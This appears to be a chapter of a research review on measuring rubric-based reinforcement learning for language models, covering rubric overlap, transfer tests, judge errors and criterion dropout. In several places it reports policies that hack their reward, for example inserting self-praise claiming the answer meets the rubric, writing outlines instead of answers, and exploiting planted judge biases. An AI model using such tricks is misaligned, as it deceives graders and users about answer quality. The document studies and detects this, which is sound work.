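These gaps are probably larger than they would be on ordinary answers, because the team selected difficult pairs, including many in which the rejected answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred answer in only 38.8% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the pairs were evidently misleading. Still, a policy trained on model-written rubrics may well produce similarly polished answers based on weak decisions.

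### Matching criteria by meaning

The most direct way to measure overlap is to compare the criteria themselves. *RubricRAG* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics, has a language model rate how similar each generated criterion is to each expert criterion, from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning). Each criterion keeps its best rating. With $C^*$ for the expert rubric and $C^g$ for the generated one,

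$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{c^* \in C^*} \max_{c^g \in C^g} \frac{\text{sim}(c^g, c^*)}{9}$$

Recall measures how much of the expert rubric the generated rubric covers. Precision measures how much of the generated rubric the expert one covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

Skalnes and colleagues applied this method to rubrics from three models and got F1 values of about 0.5. These values mostly reflect partial resemblance, not full matches for half the criteria. More than 90% of the generated criteria received a rating of at least 1 against some expert criterion, and at most 5% received a 9.

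The result also depends heavily on how the matching model's prompt defines a match. Skalnes and colleagues tried three other prompts, each with a different definition. The first counted two criteria as a match if they measure the same thing, the second if changing an answer to meet one would change the verdict on the other, and the third if meeting one logically guarantees meeting the other. Under the third definition, F1 fell to as low as 0.1 on the same rubrics. An overlap figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the matching prompt.

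*RubricBench* counts two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Rubrics from five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the annotators' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the annotators'. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the share of unmatched criteria the hallucination rate, which is too harsh a name because their annotators listed only essential requirements, usually four to six, so a reasonable criterion can have no counterpart. The matching is also inexact, as a human annotator agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200.

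Low overlap may also reflect different conventions among experts. In *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions, either from the question alone or with example rubrics from *RubricBench*. The F1 with the physicians' criteria was about 19% either way. The paper suggests that experts on the two benchmarks follow different professional standards, and that general examples can't replace clinical detail. If so, two carefully written expert rubrics could disagree considerably without either being wrong.

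### Correlating scores over a set of answers

Differently worded criteria can still reward the same answers, so an evaluator can measure overlap by comparing scores instead of wording. The evaluator grades a set of answers on both rubrics and calculates the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. *Rubricon* (2026) compares generated and expert rubrics this way on four benchmarks, including HealthBench.

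The answers can come from different models responding to one prompt, or from one source responding to many prompts. Skalnes and colleagues tried both, using eight models in one version and HealthBench's physician-written answers in the other. They also repeated a test from *RubricRAG*, which checks whether a rubric scores the physician's answer above a deliberately poor answer written to satisfy a different question's rubric. All these measures, like the F1 values, fell between 0.3 and 0.75. None of the correlations differed significantly between the three models that wrote the rubrics.

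The poor-answer test was weak because even under the physicians' own rubrics, the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. The supposedly bad answers weren't very bad, since the stronger models met only about a tenth fewer expert criteria when told to satisfy an irrelevant rubric.

The correlation between two rubrics' scores depends on which answers are scored. The eight models' answers met between 45% (Llama 4 Scout) and 67% (GPT-5) of the expert criteria. Two rubrics can both score GPT-5 above Llama 4 Scout but reward different changes to GPT-5's answers. Skalnes and colleagues construct an example in which the two rubrics' scores have a correlation of at least 0.95, yet editing answers to satisfy the generated rubric raises the expert score by only 0.125. This edit is the relevant case for a team training a single policy, because training changes one model's answers.

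### Editing an answer and rescoring it

Mehta and colleagues test individual criteria by editing an answer so that the correct verdict flips, then checking whether the judge's verdict flips too. Skalnes and colleagues propose a five-step method called interventional transfer, in which a model edits an answer to suit one rubric and a judge scores the edited answer on the other.

1. A model answers a prompt, and a judge checks the answer against both rubrics.
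2. The evaluator chooses one rubric as the target and a direction, pass or fail. The other rubric will do the measuring.
3. The model that wrote the answer edits it, changing as little as possible, until it passes every target criterion or fails every one.
4. The judge checks the edited answer against the measuring rubric.
5. The evaluator counts how many measuring criteria moved in the chosen direction, subtracts any that moved the other way, and divides by the number that could have moved.

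Over a set of prompts, this gives

$$Q = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - r_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

For prompt $i$, $h_i$ is the number of measuring criteria that could move in the chosen direction, $m_i$ is the number that did, and $r_i$ is the number that moved the opposite way. Suppose an answer misses ten expert criteria. After an edit that makes it pass the whole generated rubric, it meets two of those ten but no longer meets one expert criterion it met before. The transfer is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that satisfying one rubric fully satisfied the other, and a negative value would mean that the answer lost more expert criteria than it gained.

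Skalnes and colleagues published their results on 9 October 2026. They drew 105 prompts from HealthBench, 15 for each of its seven themes, and left out the Hard subset. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B, the larger open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each generated rubrics from the conversation alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, with a majority vote over three verdicts. The team rephrased negative criteria positively and ignored the weights, so each rubric became a plain checklist.

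| Edit | Measured on | Result | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Gains 11% of missed criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the others | 78 |
| Pass every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics | 118 |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Loses 55–70% of criteria met | 339 |
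| Fail every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Loses 40–65% of criteria met | 277 |

An answer that meets every criterion in a model-written rubric therefore makes up at most about a ninth of its shortfall by the physicians' standards. Opus 5's rubrics did significantly better than Qwen3.8-27B's, but their advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Flash's could be due to chance. When an answer gets worse on one rubric, it usually gets much worse on the other. The paper concludes that generated rubrics are more useful for detecting when answers get worse than as a target for improving them.

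The size of the edits explains some of this asymmetry. To fail every generated criterion, GPT-5.6-Terra cut its answers to 42% of their original length on average. Almost any rubric would give a lower score to an answer that had lost more than half its text. The passing edits changed far fewer words, so they were less likely to affect anything else.

Editing the original answer for one criterion at a time gives a fairer comparison, although the edits that made it fail a criterion still changed about twice as many words as those that made it pass. When an edit met a generated criterion that the answer had missed, no expert criterion improved in 82% to 87% of cases. When an edit made the answer fail a generated criterion it had met, the answer lost nothing on the expert rubric in only 47% to 57% of cases. The asymmetry is therefore not just a result of deleting half an answer.

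A likely reason is that a strong model already does most of what the two rubrics agree on. On the 0-to-9 scale, generated criteria that the answers met averaged about 4.5 in similarity to their closest expert criterion, and those the answers missed averaged about 3.5. The missed criteria were more particular to one author. If this is right, overlap will shrink as a policy improves, because the policy will meet the shared requirements first.

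Redundancy within a rubric also enlarges the losses, because a response can lose several points from one deleted passage but usually gains fewer from one added passage. When an edit removed something that met one of the physicians' criteria, at least one other criterion also failed in 53% of cases. When an edit supplied something missing, another criterion improved in 29% of cases.

The study has limits beyond its size. Most of its results concern answers from a single model. When the team repeated the whole-rubric edits with other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 did not show the same asymmetry. A model also made all the edits, and the published algorithm does not check that an edited answer meets every target criterion, so incomplete edits could make transfer look lower than it is. Because the study ignores the weights, recovering a vital warning counts the same as recovering a minor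 tip. Skalnes and colleagues also did not give the generators reference answers, which many training rubrics rely on.

### The gap to expect without gaming

Where the edits in this study succeeded, the answers actually contained what the generated rubric required rather than tricking the judge, yet the expert score barely changed. Suppose a policy's answers start at 0.5 on both rubrics and training raises them to 1 on the training rubric. If the answers now also meet 11% of the held-out criteria they had missed, the held-out score rises to about 0.56. The gap between the two scores is then about 0.44, even though the answers actually meet every training criterion. With no transfer, the gap would be 0.5.

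But training may transfer better than editing. A minimal edit to satisfy a checklist is close to teaching to the test, while training over thousands of prompts can change general habits, such as checking for warning signs. In *ConRub-Med*, training on model-written rubrics raised a small policy's score on the physicians' criteria of HealthBench Hard from 6.3 to about 25. That policy started much lower than GPT-5.6-Terra, so it presumably had yet to meet many of the requirements that both rubrics share.

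Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, using expert-written rubrics as the reward, and found an intermediate amount of transfer. On new prompts from the same authors, the share of criteria the model met rose by 15.5 percentage points. On two benchmarks from other teams, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, its scores rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The smaller gains could be due to criterion targeting or to the different tasks and standards of those benchmarks.

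Before training, a team can estimate how large a gap to expect between its two rubrics' scores when answers genuinely improve. It edits the starting policy's answers to pass the training rubric, has someone confirm that the edits are sound, and measures how much the held-out score rises. If the edits barely raise that score, a flat held-out score during training is weak evidence of criterion targeting, because genuine gains on the training rubric might also have produced it. A flat score is more suspicious if the edits raised the held-out score substantially. The test is worth repeating on answers from later in training, since the policy may already do most of what both rubrics reward.

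## Measuring the gap between training and held-out scores

Editing the starting policy's answers gives a team an estimate of the gap to expect. The team finds the actual gap by grading the policy on both rubrics during training. Grading it only at the end isn't enough, because a harder held-out rubric would produce a gap even without training.

### From saved checkpoints to two curves

The measurement has five steps.

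1. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, before training starts and at regular intervals afterwards.
2. Have every checkpoint answer the same prompts, none of them from the training set, with the same sampling settings and length limit.
3. Have one judge grade each answer on both rubrics, with the same aggregation rule.
4. Average the scores on each rubric and subtract the untrained model's average on that rubric.
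5. Plot the two gains against the number of training steps.

Step 3 requires training rubrics for the test prompts. The person or model that wrote the original training rubrics should write these too, under the same instructions. A reference judge should score the outputs, because the training judge's leniency could raise both curves.

The prompts should stay the same across checkpoints, because a new sample might be easier and make the policy seem to have improved. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench, they drew 1,000 conversations at random, used the same set for every checkpoint, and had GPT-4.1 as the only grader.

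Let $T_t$ be the average training-rubric score at checkpoint $t$ and $H_t$ the average held-out score of the same answers, with $t = 0$ for the untrained model. The score gap is

$$G_t = T_t - H_t$$

Gap growth is the change in the score gap since the untrained model, which is also the distance between the two curves in the plot:

$$G_t - G_0 = (T_t - T_0) - (H_t - H_0)$$

The share of the training gain that transfers is

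$$\frac{H_t - H_0}{T_t - T_0}$$

Suppose the training-rubric score rises from 60 to 90 and the held-out score from 30 to 40. The score gap goes from 30 to 50 points, so gap growth is 20 points. A third of the training gain transfers to the held-out score. The final scores alone show a gap of 50 points, but 30 of those points were there before training.

The share is unreliable early in training, when its denominator, the gain on the training rubric, is close to zero. A policy that has gained 2 points on the training rubric and 3 on the held-out one has a share of 150%, which is probably noise.

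If the held-out curve rises and then falls while the training curve keeps rising, the answers are getting worse by the held-out rubric's standards. A held-out curve that levels off is harder to interpret, because real improvement on one rubric may barely raise the score on another.

### Points and headroom

The same gains can also be measured as shares of headroom, the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. On the training rubric, the policy gained 30 of a possible 40 points, or 75% of its headroom. On the held-out rubric, it gained 10 of a possible 70, or 14%. A third of the gain transferred when measured in points, but less than a fifth when measured as a share of headroom.

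The two units can even give opposite results for which score improved more. If the training-rubric score rises from 80 to 90 and the held-out score rises from 30 to 50, the held-out score gains twice as many points and the gap shrinks from 50 to 40. As a share of headroom, however, the policy gains 50% on the training rubric and only 29% on the held-out one. From the same grades, one team could report that the gap had narrowed and another that the policy had improved mainly on its training rubric.

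Both units depend on doubtful assumptions. Measuring in points means counting a rise from 30 to 40 as equal to a rise from 80 to 90, although the last few criteria are often the hardest to meet. Headroom is calculated as if a perfect score were attainable, but even the physicians who answered ClinConsensus cases fell far short of one. It is safest to choose the unit before training and to publish all four averages so that readers can calculate the gap in the other unit. A fall in the held-out score is a fall in both units, so it is stronger evidence than a difference between two gains.

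### Training one policy on each rubric

Subtracting the starting scores removes a fixed difference in difficulty, but one rubric may also be easier to improve on, perhaps because its criteria mostly cover things that any training on similar prompts would teach. To account for this, a crossed design trains two policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, using rubric A as the reward for one and rubric B for the other. One judge then grades both policies on both rubrics, and each rubric is held out for the policy that didn't train on it.

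These scores are invented:

| | Score on rubric A | Score on rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40 | 25 |
| Policy trained on A | 75 | 35 |
| Policy trained on B | 60 | 50 |

Write $S_{AB}$ for the score on rubric B of the policy trained on A, and so on. The interaction is

$$I = (S_{AA} - S_{AB}) - (S_{BA} - S_{BB})$$

With the invented scores, the interaction is (75 − 35) − (60 − 50), or 30. If rubric B were ten points harder for everyone, $S_{AB}$ and $S_{BB}$ would both fall by ten and the interaction would still be 30. The interaction is the sum of two advantages, one for each policy on the rubric it trained on, so the average advantage is 15 points. Within each column of the table, the policy trained on that rubric leads by 15 points.

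Gap growth alone would have been misleading here. For the policy trained on A, the gap between its own rubric and the other one grew by 25 points, from 15 to 40. For the policy trained on B, it grew by only 5, from −15 to −10. The scores are consistent with training on either rubric raising scores by 20 points on A and 10 on B, plus 15 more on the rubric used for training. A team that trained only one policy and relied on gap growth would overestimate this 15-point advantage by 10 points if it trained on A, and underestimate it by 10 if it trained on B.

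The design requires two training runs, and it works poorly if a policy scores close to full marks on either rubric, because the scores then can't reflect its full advantage on that rubric. It also can't distinguish criterion targeting from honest learning, because a policy that has really learned what rubric A's writers care about will do better on rubric A too.

Gunjal and colleagues compared policies trained on physicians' and on model-written rubrics, but they graded both with the physicians' criteria only, which is half of a crossed design. The policy trained on model-written rubrics may have been better overall, which would hide an advantage for the other policy on the physicians' criteria. Grading both policies on model-written rubrics as well would have shown whether this happened.

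### State tests and a second test in schools

Education researchers use the same kind of comparison to check whether rising test scores mean that students have learned more. American states judge schools by their scores on a state test, so teachers have a reason to prepare students for that specific test. Researchers compare the results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students and has much lower stakes for schools. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the two should have moved more or less together, and he called the state gains "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky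 educators attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky was an extreme case. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) found that state scores nationwide rose faster than NAEP scores from 2009 to 2024, by an average of only about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They point out that the tests may also cover different content, and that measured trends are imprecise. Roughly half of the variation in two-year trends between states was error, even though NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject. A trend includes the errors of the two measurements it compares, and gap growth combines four measurements, so it can be noisier still.

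### How many prompts and how many runs

The usual way to estimate this error is to resample the prompts. Each prompt has four scores, one for the untrained model and one for the trained policy on each rubric. The evaluator randomly draws a new set from the original prompts, allowing repeats, keeps each prompt's four scores together, and recalculates gap growth. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

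For an average over prompts, a formula gives nearly the same answer. If the gap growth of single prompts has standard deviation $s$ and there are $n$ prompts, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin of error is 0.034, or about 3.4 points either way. A measured 3-point increase in the gap would then be compatible with no increase. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

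A hard prompt tends to lower all four of its scores, so keeping them together lets much of the difficulty cancel in the subtraction. If the evaluator instead used a different set of 300 prompts for each of the four averages, and the scores in each set had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin would double to 6.8 points. Counting each criterion as a separate observation would make the margin too small, because twelve criteria applied to the same answer tend to pass or fail together. The 300 prompts therefore provide much less information than 3,600 independent verdicts would.

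Resampling prompts shows how precisely a team has measured one policy, but not how much the result would vary if the team trained again with a different random seed. The seed changes the order of the prompts and the answers the policy tries, so the policy may learn a trick in one run but not another. Suppose three runs with different seeds end with gap growths of 12, 15 and 21 points. The mean is 16 and the standard error is 2.6, but with only three runs the 95% margin is 4.3 standard errors, so the interval goes from about 5 to 27 points. More prompts would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

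### Two judges in *Rubric Dropout*

Yang and colleagues tracked their policies throughout training, but they compared two judges on the same rubric, whereas the procedure above uses one judge and two rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection whose rubrics average about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. Some of these criteria are easy to satisfy without giving a better answer. One rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

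Every 20 training steps, the medical policies answered the HealthBench-Hard prompts, which have about 12 criteria each. The science policies answered questions from ResearchQA, and the reported scores cover the 368 prompts that never appeared in training. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, both graded every answer.

Both judges' medical scores for the largest model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

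Sampling error can't explain a fall of more than 20 points on 368 prompts. The 3-point fall in medicine is less certain, and the peak is the highest of about thirty noisy readings, so it probably overstates the policy's best performance a little. (Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score has the same problem.) But the two smaller models also declined in medicine, from 27.9% to 23.2% and from 19.8% to 16.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

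Both judges applied the same held-out criteria to the same answers, so the difference between their scores comes from the judging, not from a difference between training and held-out rubrics. Measuring the gap between rubrics would also have required RubricHub-style rubrics for the HealthBench-Hard prompts and a single judge to grade the answers with both sets of rubrics.

Yang and colleagues treat the two scores moving in opposite directions as the sign of reward hacking and draw no conclusions from the size of the gap. Their stronger judge is imperfect and may be too strict. But if it were always ten points too strict, its whole curve would shift down by ten points, and that shift couldn't make its scores fall while the other judge's scores rise. The size of the gap is less informative, even when a judge's pattern of errors stays fixed. For example, a lenient judge that passes half of the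 criteria an answer fails will overrate weak answers more than strong ones, so the gap will change as answers improve, even though both scores move in the same direction.

This reasoning fails if a judge's errors change along with the policy. For example, the stronger judge might be unfairly harsh on long answers while the policy's answers grow longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias from the curves alone, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the policy trained without dropout produced mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers hit the length limit. That makes a real decline more likely than a change in the judge's errors.

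### Why 98.0 and 28.2 are not a gap

On its training prompts, the largest medical policy averaged 98.0% over steps 400 to 600. It is tempting to set this beside the 28.2% on HealthBench-Hard and report a gap of 70 points. But the prompts, the criteria, their authors and the judge all differ between the two figures. The difference between the two judges averaged 40.3 points over the same steps, which puts the training judge's score on HealthBench-Hard at about 68.5% and splits the 70 points in two:

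| Prompts and rubrics | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, training prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard | GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2 |

The first drop, of 29.5 points, comes from changing the prompts and the rubrics together, and part of it must reflect the difficulty of HealthBench-Hard. The second drop, of 40.3 points, comes from changing the judge. The sizes of the two drops also depend on the order of the changes, because the stronger judge might have rejected more or fewer verdicts on the training prompts than on HealthBench-Hard. Without the untrained model's scores, nobody can tell how much of either drop existed before training.

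### Dropping criteria at random

The experiments were mainly meant to test a remedy. At each training step, Yang and colleagues left a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stayed fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only on the steps that include that criterion. Koretz had the same concern about school tests, arguing in another Education Week piece (2008) that teachers can inflate scores only if the content, format, style or scoring of the coming test is somewhat predictable.

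The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, as percentages.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

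Dropout raised the held-out score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Peak held-out scores were about the same with and without dropout, so it mainly slowed the later decline. The largest science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria missing. Scores on the full training rubric differed by at most 1.5 points, so dropout had not simply slowed training down.

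The eleven improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two dropout runs in each row share one comparison run. If that run happened to go badly, both would look good. The team repeated only one setting in the table, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The largest medical gain in the study, 3 points, disappeared in the repeat. The medical gains at 8B are smaller than the difference between these two runs, so they may also be due to chance.

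Results from a wider set of dropout rates support this caution. The 8B medical runs scored 28.7 at 20% dropout, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. The paper recommends rates between 30% and 50%, but these uneven differences could come largely from variation between runs. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8B are more convincing, although the science runs were not repeated to measure how much they vary.

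Dropout works less well when a rubric asks for the same thing several times. If three criteria reward the same summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a variant that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. In the comparison they report, this variant beat ordinary dropout for every model size in both subjects, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, again for the 4B medical policy, came from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%.

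A policy can also improve while the gap between the two judges' scores widens. For the smallest medical model, 30% dropout raised the stronger judge's score by 1.7 points and the training judge's by 2.4, so the gap grew from 50.0 to 50.7. An evaluator tracking only the gap would have concluded that dropout made the policy slightly worse.

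## Separating judge errors from faults in the rubric

Comparing two judges on one rubric, as Yang and colleagues did, can expose a judge that gives credit too easily but not a poor rubric, because both judges apply the same criteria. A policy can gain undeserved points from either fault. For example, a criterion might be "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today". A policy exploits the judge if it earns the points by writing "this answer explains when to see a doctor" without ever giving the advice. It exploits the rubric if it gives the advice in the middle of two pages of padding and no criterion penalizes padding. In that case, a better judge would award the same points.

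A team can fix judge errors by using a better judge, but faults in the rubric require better criteria, so it helps to know which problem the team has. Three comparisons can tell them apart.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers and rubric, stronger judge | The training judge gave credit wrongly | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Same answers and judge, another rubric | The gains depend on the training rubric's criteria | Tricks that fool this judge under any rubric |
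| Strong judges compare trained and untrained answers without a rubric | The rubric omits something that matters | The judges' own biases, such as a taste for long or short answers |

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues made the first and third of these comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each of two subjects, medicine and science. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To choose the training judges, the team had several candidates grade answers to 1,000 prompts per subject and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, which agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The weak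 judge's errors were mostly lenient, especially in science, where it wrongly marked 19.8% of criteria as met and 4.4% as unmet.

The panel members are also models, so the team compared all the judges' verdicts with those of human experts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between .79 and .81. GPT-OSS-120B scored .80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored .76 in medicine and .75 in science. The weak judge is therefore only slightly worse than the others on ordinary answers.

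Training made this difference matter much more. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in medicine, its scores kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 24.6 to a peak of 37.9 and ended at 36.0. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, its scores and the panel's stayed close throughout.

### How many new points are undeserved

A rising average combines points the policy has earned with points the judge has given by mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues separate them by looking only at criteria that the policy has just begun to get credit for. At each evaluation, they calculate

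$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every prompt. $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, one worth 8 points and three worth 4 each. The panel accepts the 8-point criterion, unanimously rejects two of the 4-point ones, and votes two to one against the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%. If a majority were enough, it would be 12/20, or 60%.

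With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies were no less prone to the problem. When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores overall.

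Gaming probably doesn't explain all of the starting value of 39%, because a criterion whose verdict changes between two checkpoints is often borderline, and judges make more mistakes on borderline criteria. The rise is better evidence of gaming, although the rate can also rise when genuine improvements become rarer. Both seem to have happened in the weak-judge runs, since the number of wrong credits grew as the panel's score levelled off.

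The paper calls its rates a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections. This assumes the panel is right when it is unanimous. GPT-OSS-120B matched the human experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the judge had wrongly credited in the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the cases into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

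- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted some of them. An answer names the right drug without the maximum dose and gets credit for "names the drug and its maximum dose".
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. An answer recommends a clinic visit and gets credit for explaining why the visit is necessary.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related claim or just the right topic. An answer warns that aspirin can upset the stomach and gets credit for warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction in children.

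The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The paper concludes that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from one model's particular weaknesses. However, GPT-5.4 was part of the panel, so it was explaining verdicts it had helped to overrule, and its explanations assume the panel was right.

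In nearly a third of all cases, a criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria would prevent many of these errors, as long as each part still makes sense on its own.

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the team also devised a measure that doesn't use a judge, the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The gap is how much less probable these answers become, per token, when the policy doesn't have the rubric. A small gap means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. In each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure is therefore useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't reveal a poor rubric, because it measures how closely the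 policy approaches the answers the rubric calls for.

### Tricks that work under any rubric

A second rubric doesn't protect against a trick that works on the judge whatever the criteria are. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge are the simplest case, because the resulting bonus didn't depend on the rubric. If they had used the biased judge to grade the answers on a training rubric and a held-out rubric, both scores would have included the same bonus. It would have cancelled out of the gap between the scores, so growth in that gap would not have revealed the hacking.

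Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words, a fixed format, a warm tone and self-praise. In the six runs where the policy exploited the bias, it began doing so between steps 68 and 478. The timing seemed to depend on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does.

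| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, so training for good answers discouraged it and the policy took longer to learn to exploit the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a short training run can appear free of this problem only because it ended too early.

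The health runs also show that a policy can hack its reward and still score higher on a benchmark than it did before training. The policies that exploited the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2 on HealthBench, slightly above the untrained model but below the policy trained without a planted bias. An evaluator who had only the scores from before and after training would have seen an improvement and missed that it was smaller than it would have been without the bias.

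Reading the answers can reveal hacking that doesn't show in the scores, especially if the reader compares different stages of training. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores. By comparing early and late answers, the agent detected the hacking in all six runs. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed it in three of them.

Self-praise also appears without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* describes a policy that first imitated a larger model's answers to science questions and then trained with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The larger model had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize the score. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or including claims about their own quality. One prompt asked the policy to derive the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics.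 The excerpt printed in the paper has no derivation, but it includes claims that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer full marks, while an answer from a differently trained policy that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648.

The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with new instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The answers, the rubrics and the judge model stayed the same, so the original instructions had left the judge vulnerable to the trick. Changing a judge's instructions is a cheap test to run before paying for a stronger judge.

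For the paper's own training method, the same check lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop offers little reassurance, because the team regraded only the 1.7% of this policy's answers that the search had flagged. The rest kept their original scores, so the average could hardly have changed. To measure how much credit the stricter instructions take from honest answers, the team would have to regrade all the answers from both policies.

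In another run, the larger model's instructions were to write a complete answer and didn't mention maximizing the score. The policy learned a different trick, which was to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide an example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. When the judge had to find the content itself, the run's average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

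### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

With a strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues avoided most of these problems, and their medical policy also did well on a rubric from other authors. They had trained it on RubricHub's generated rubrics. On HealthBench, its score rose from 21.4 before training to 31.9 at step 350, and was still 31.6 at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and slipped to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text says a quarter, but its table gives 19%.)

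The team then compared the strong-judge policy's final answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. These figures don't quite match the paper's counts, which give about 86% and 82% for the prompts where neither comparison was a tie, but both sets of figures show a clear reversal.

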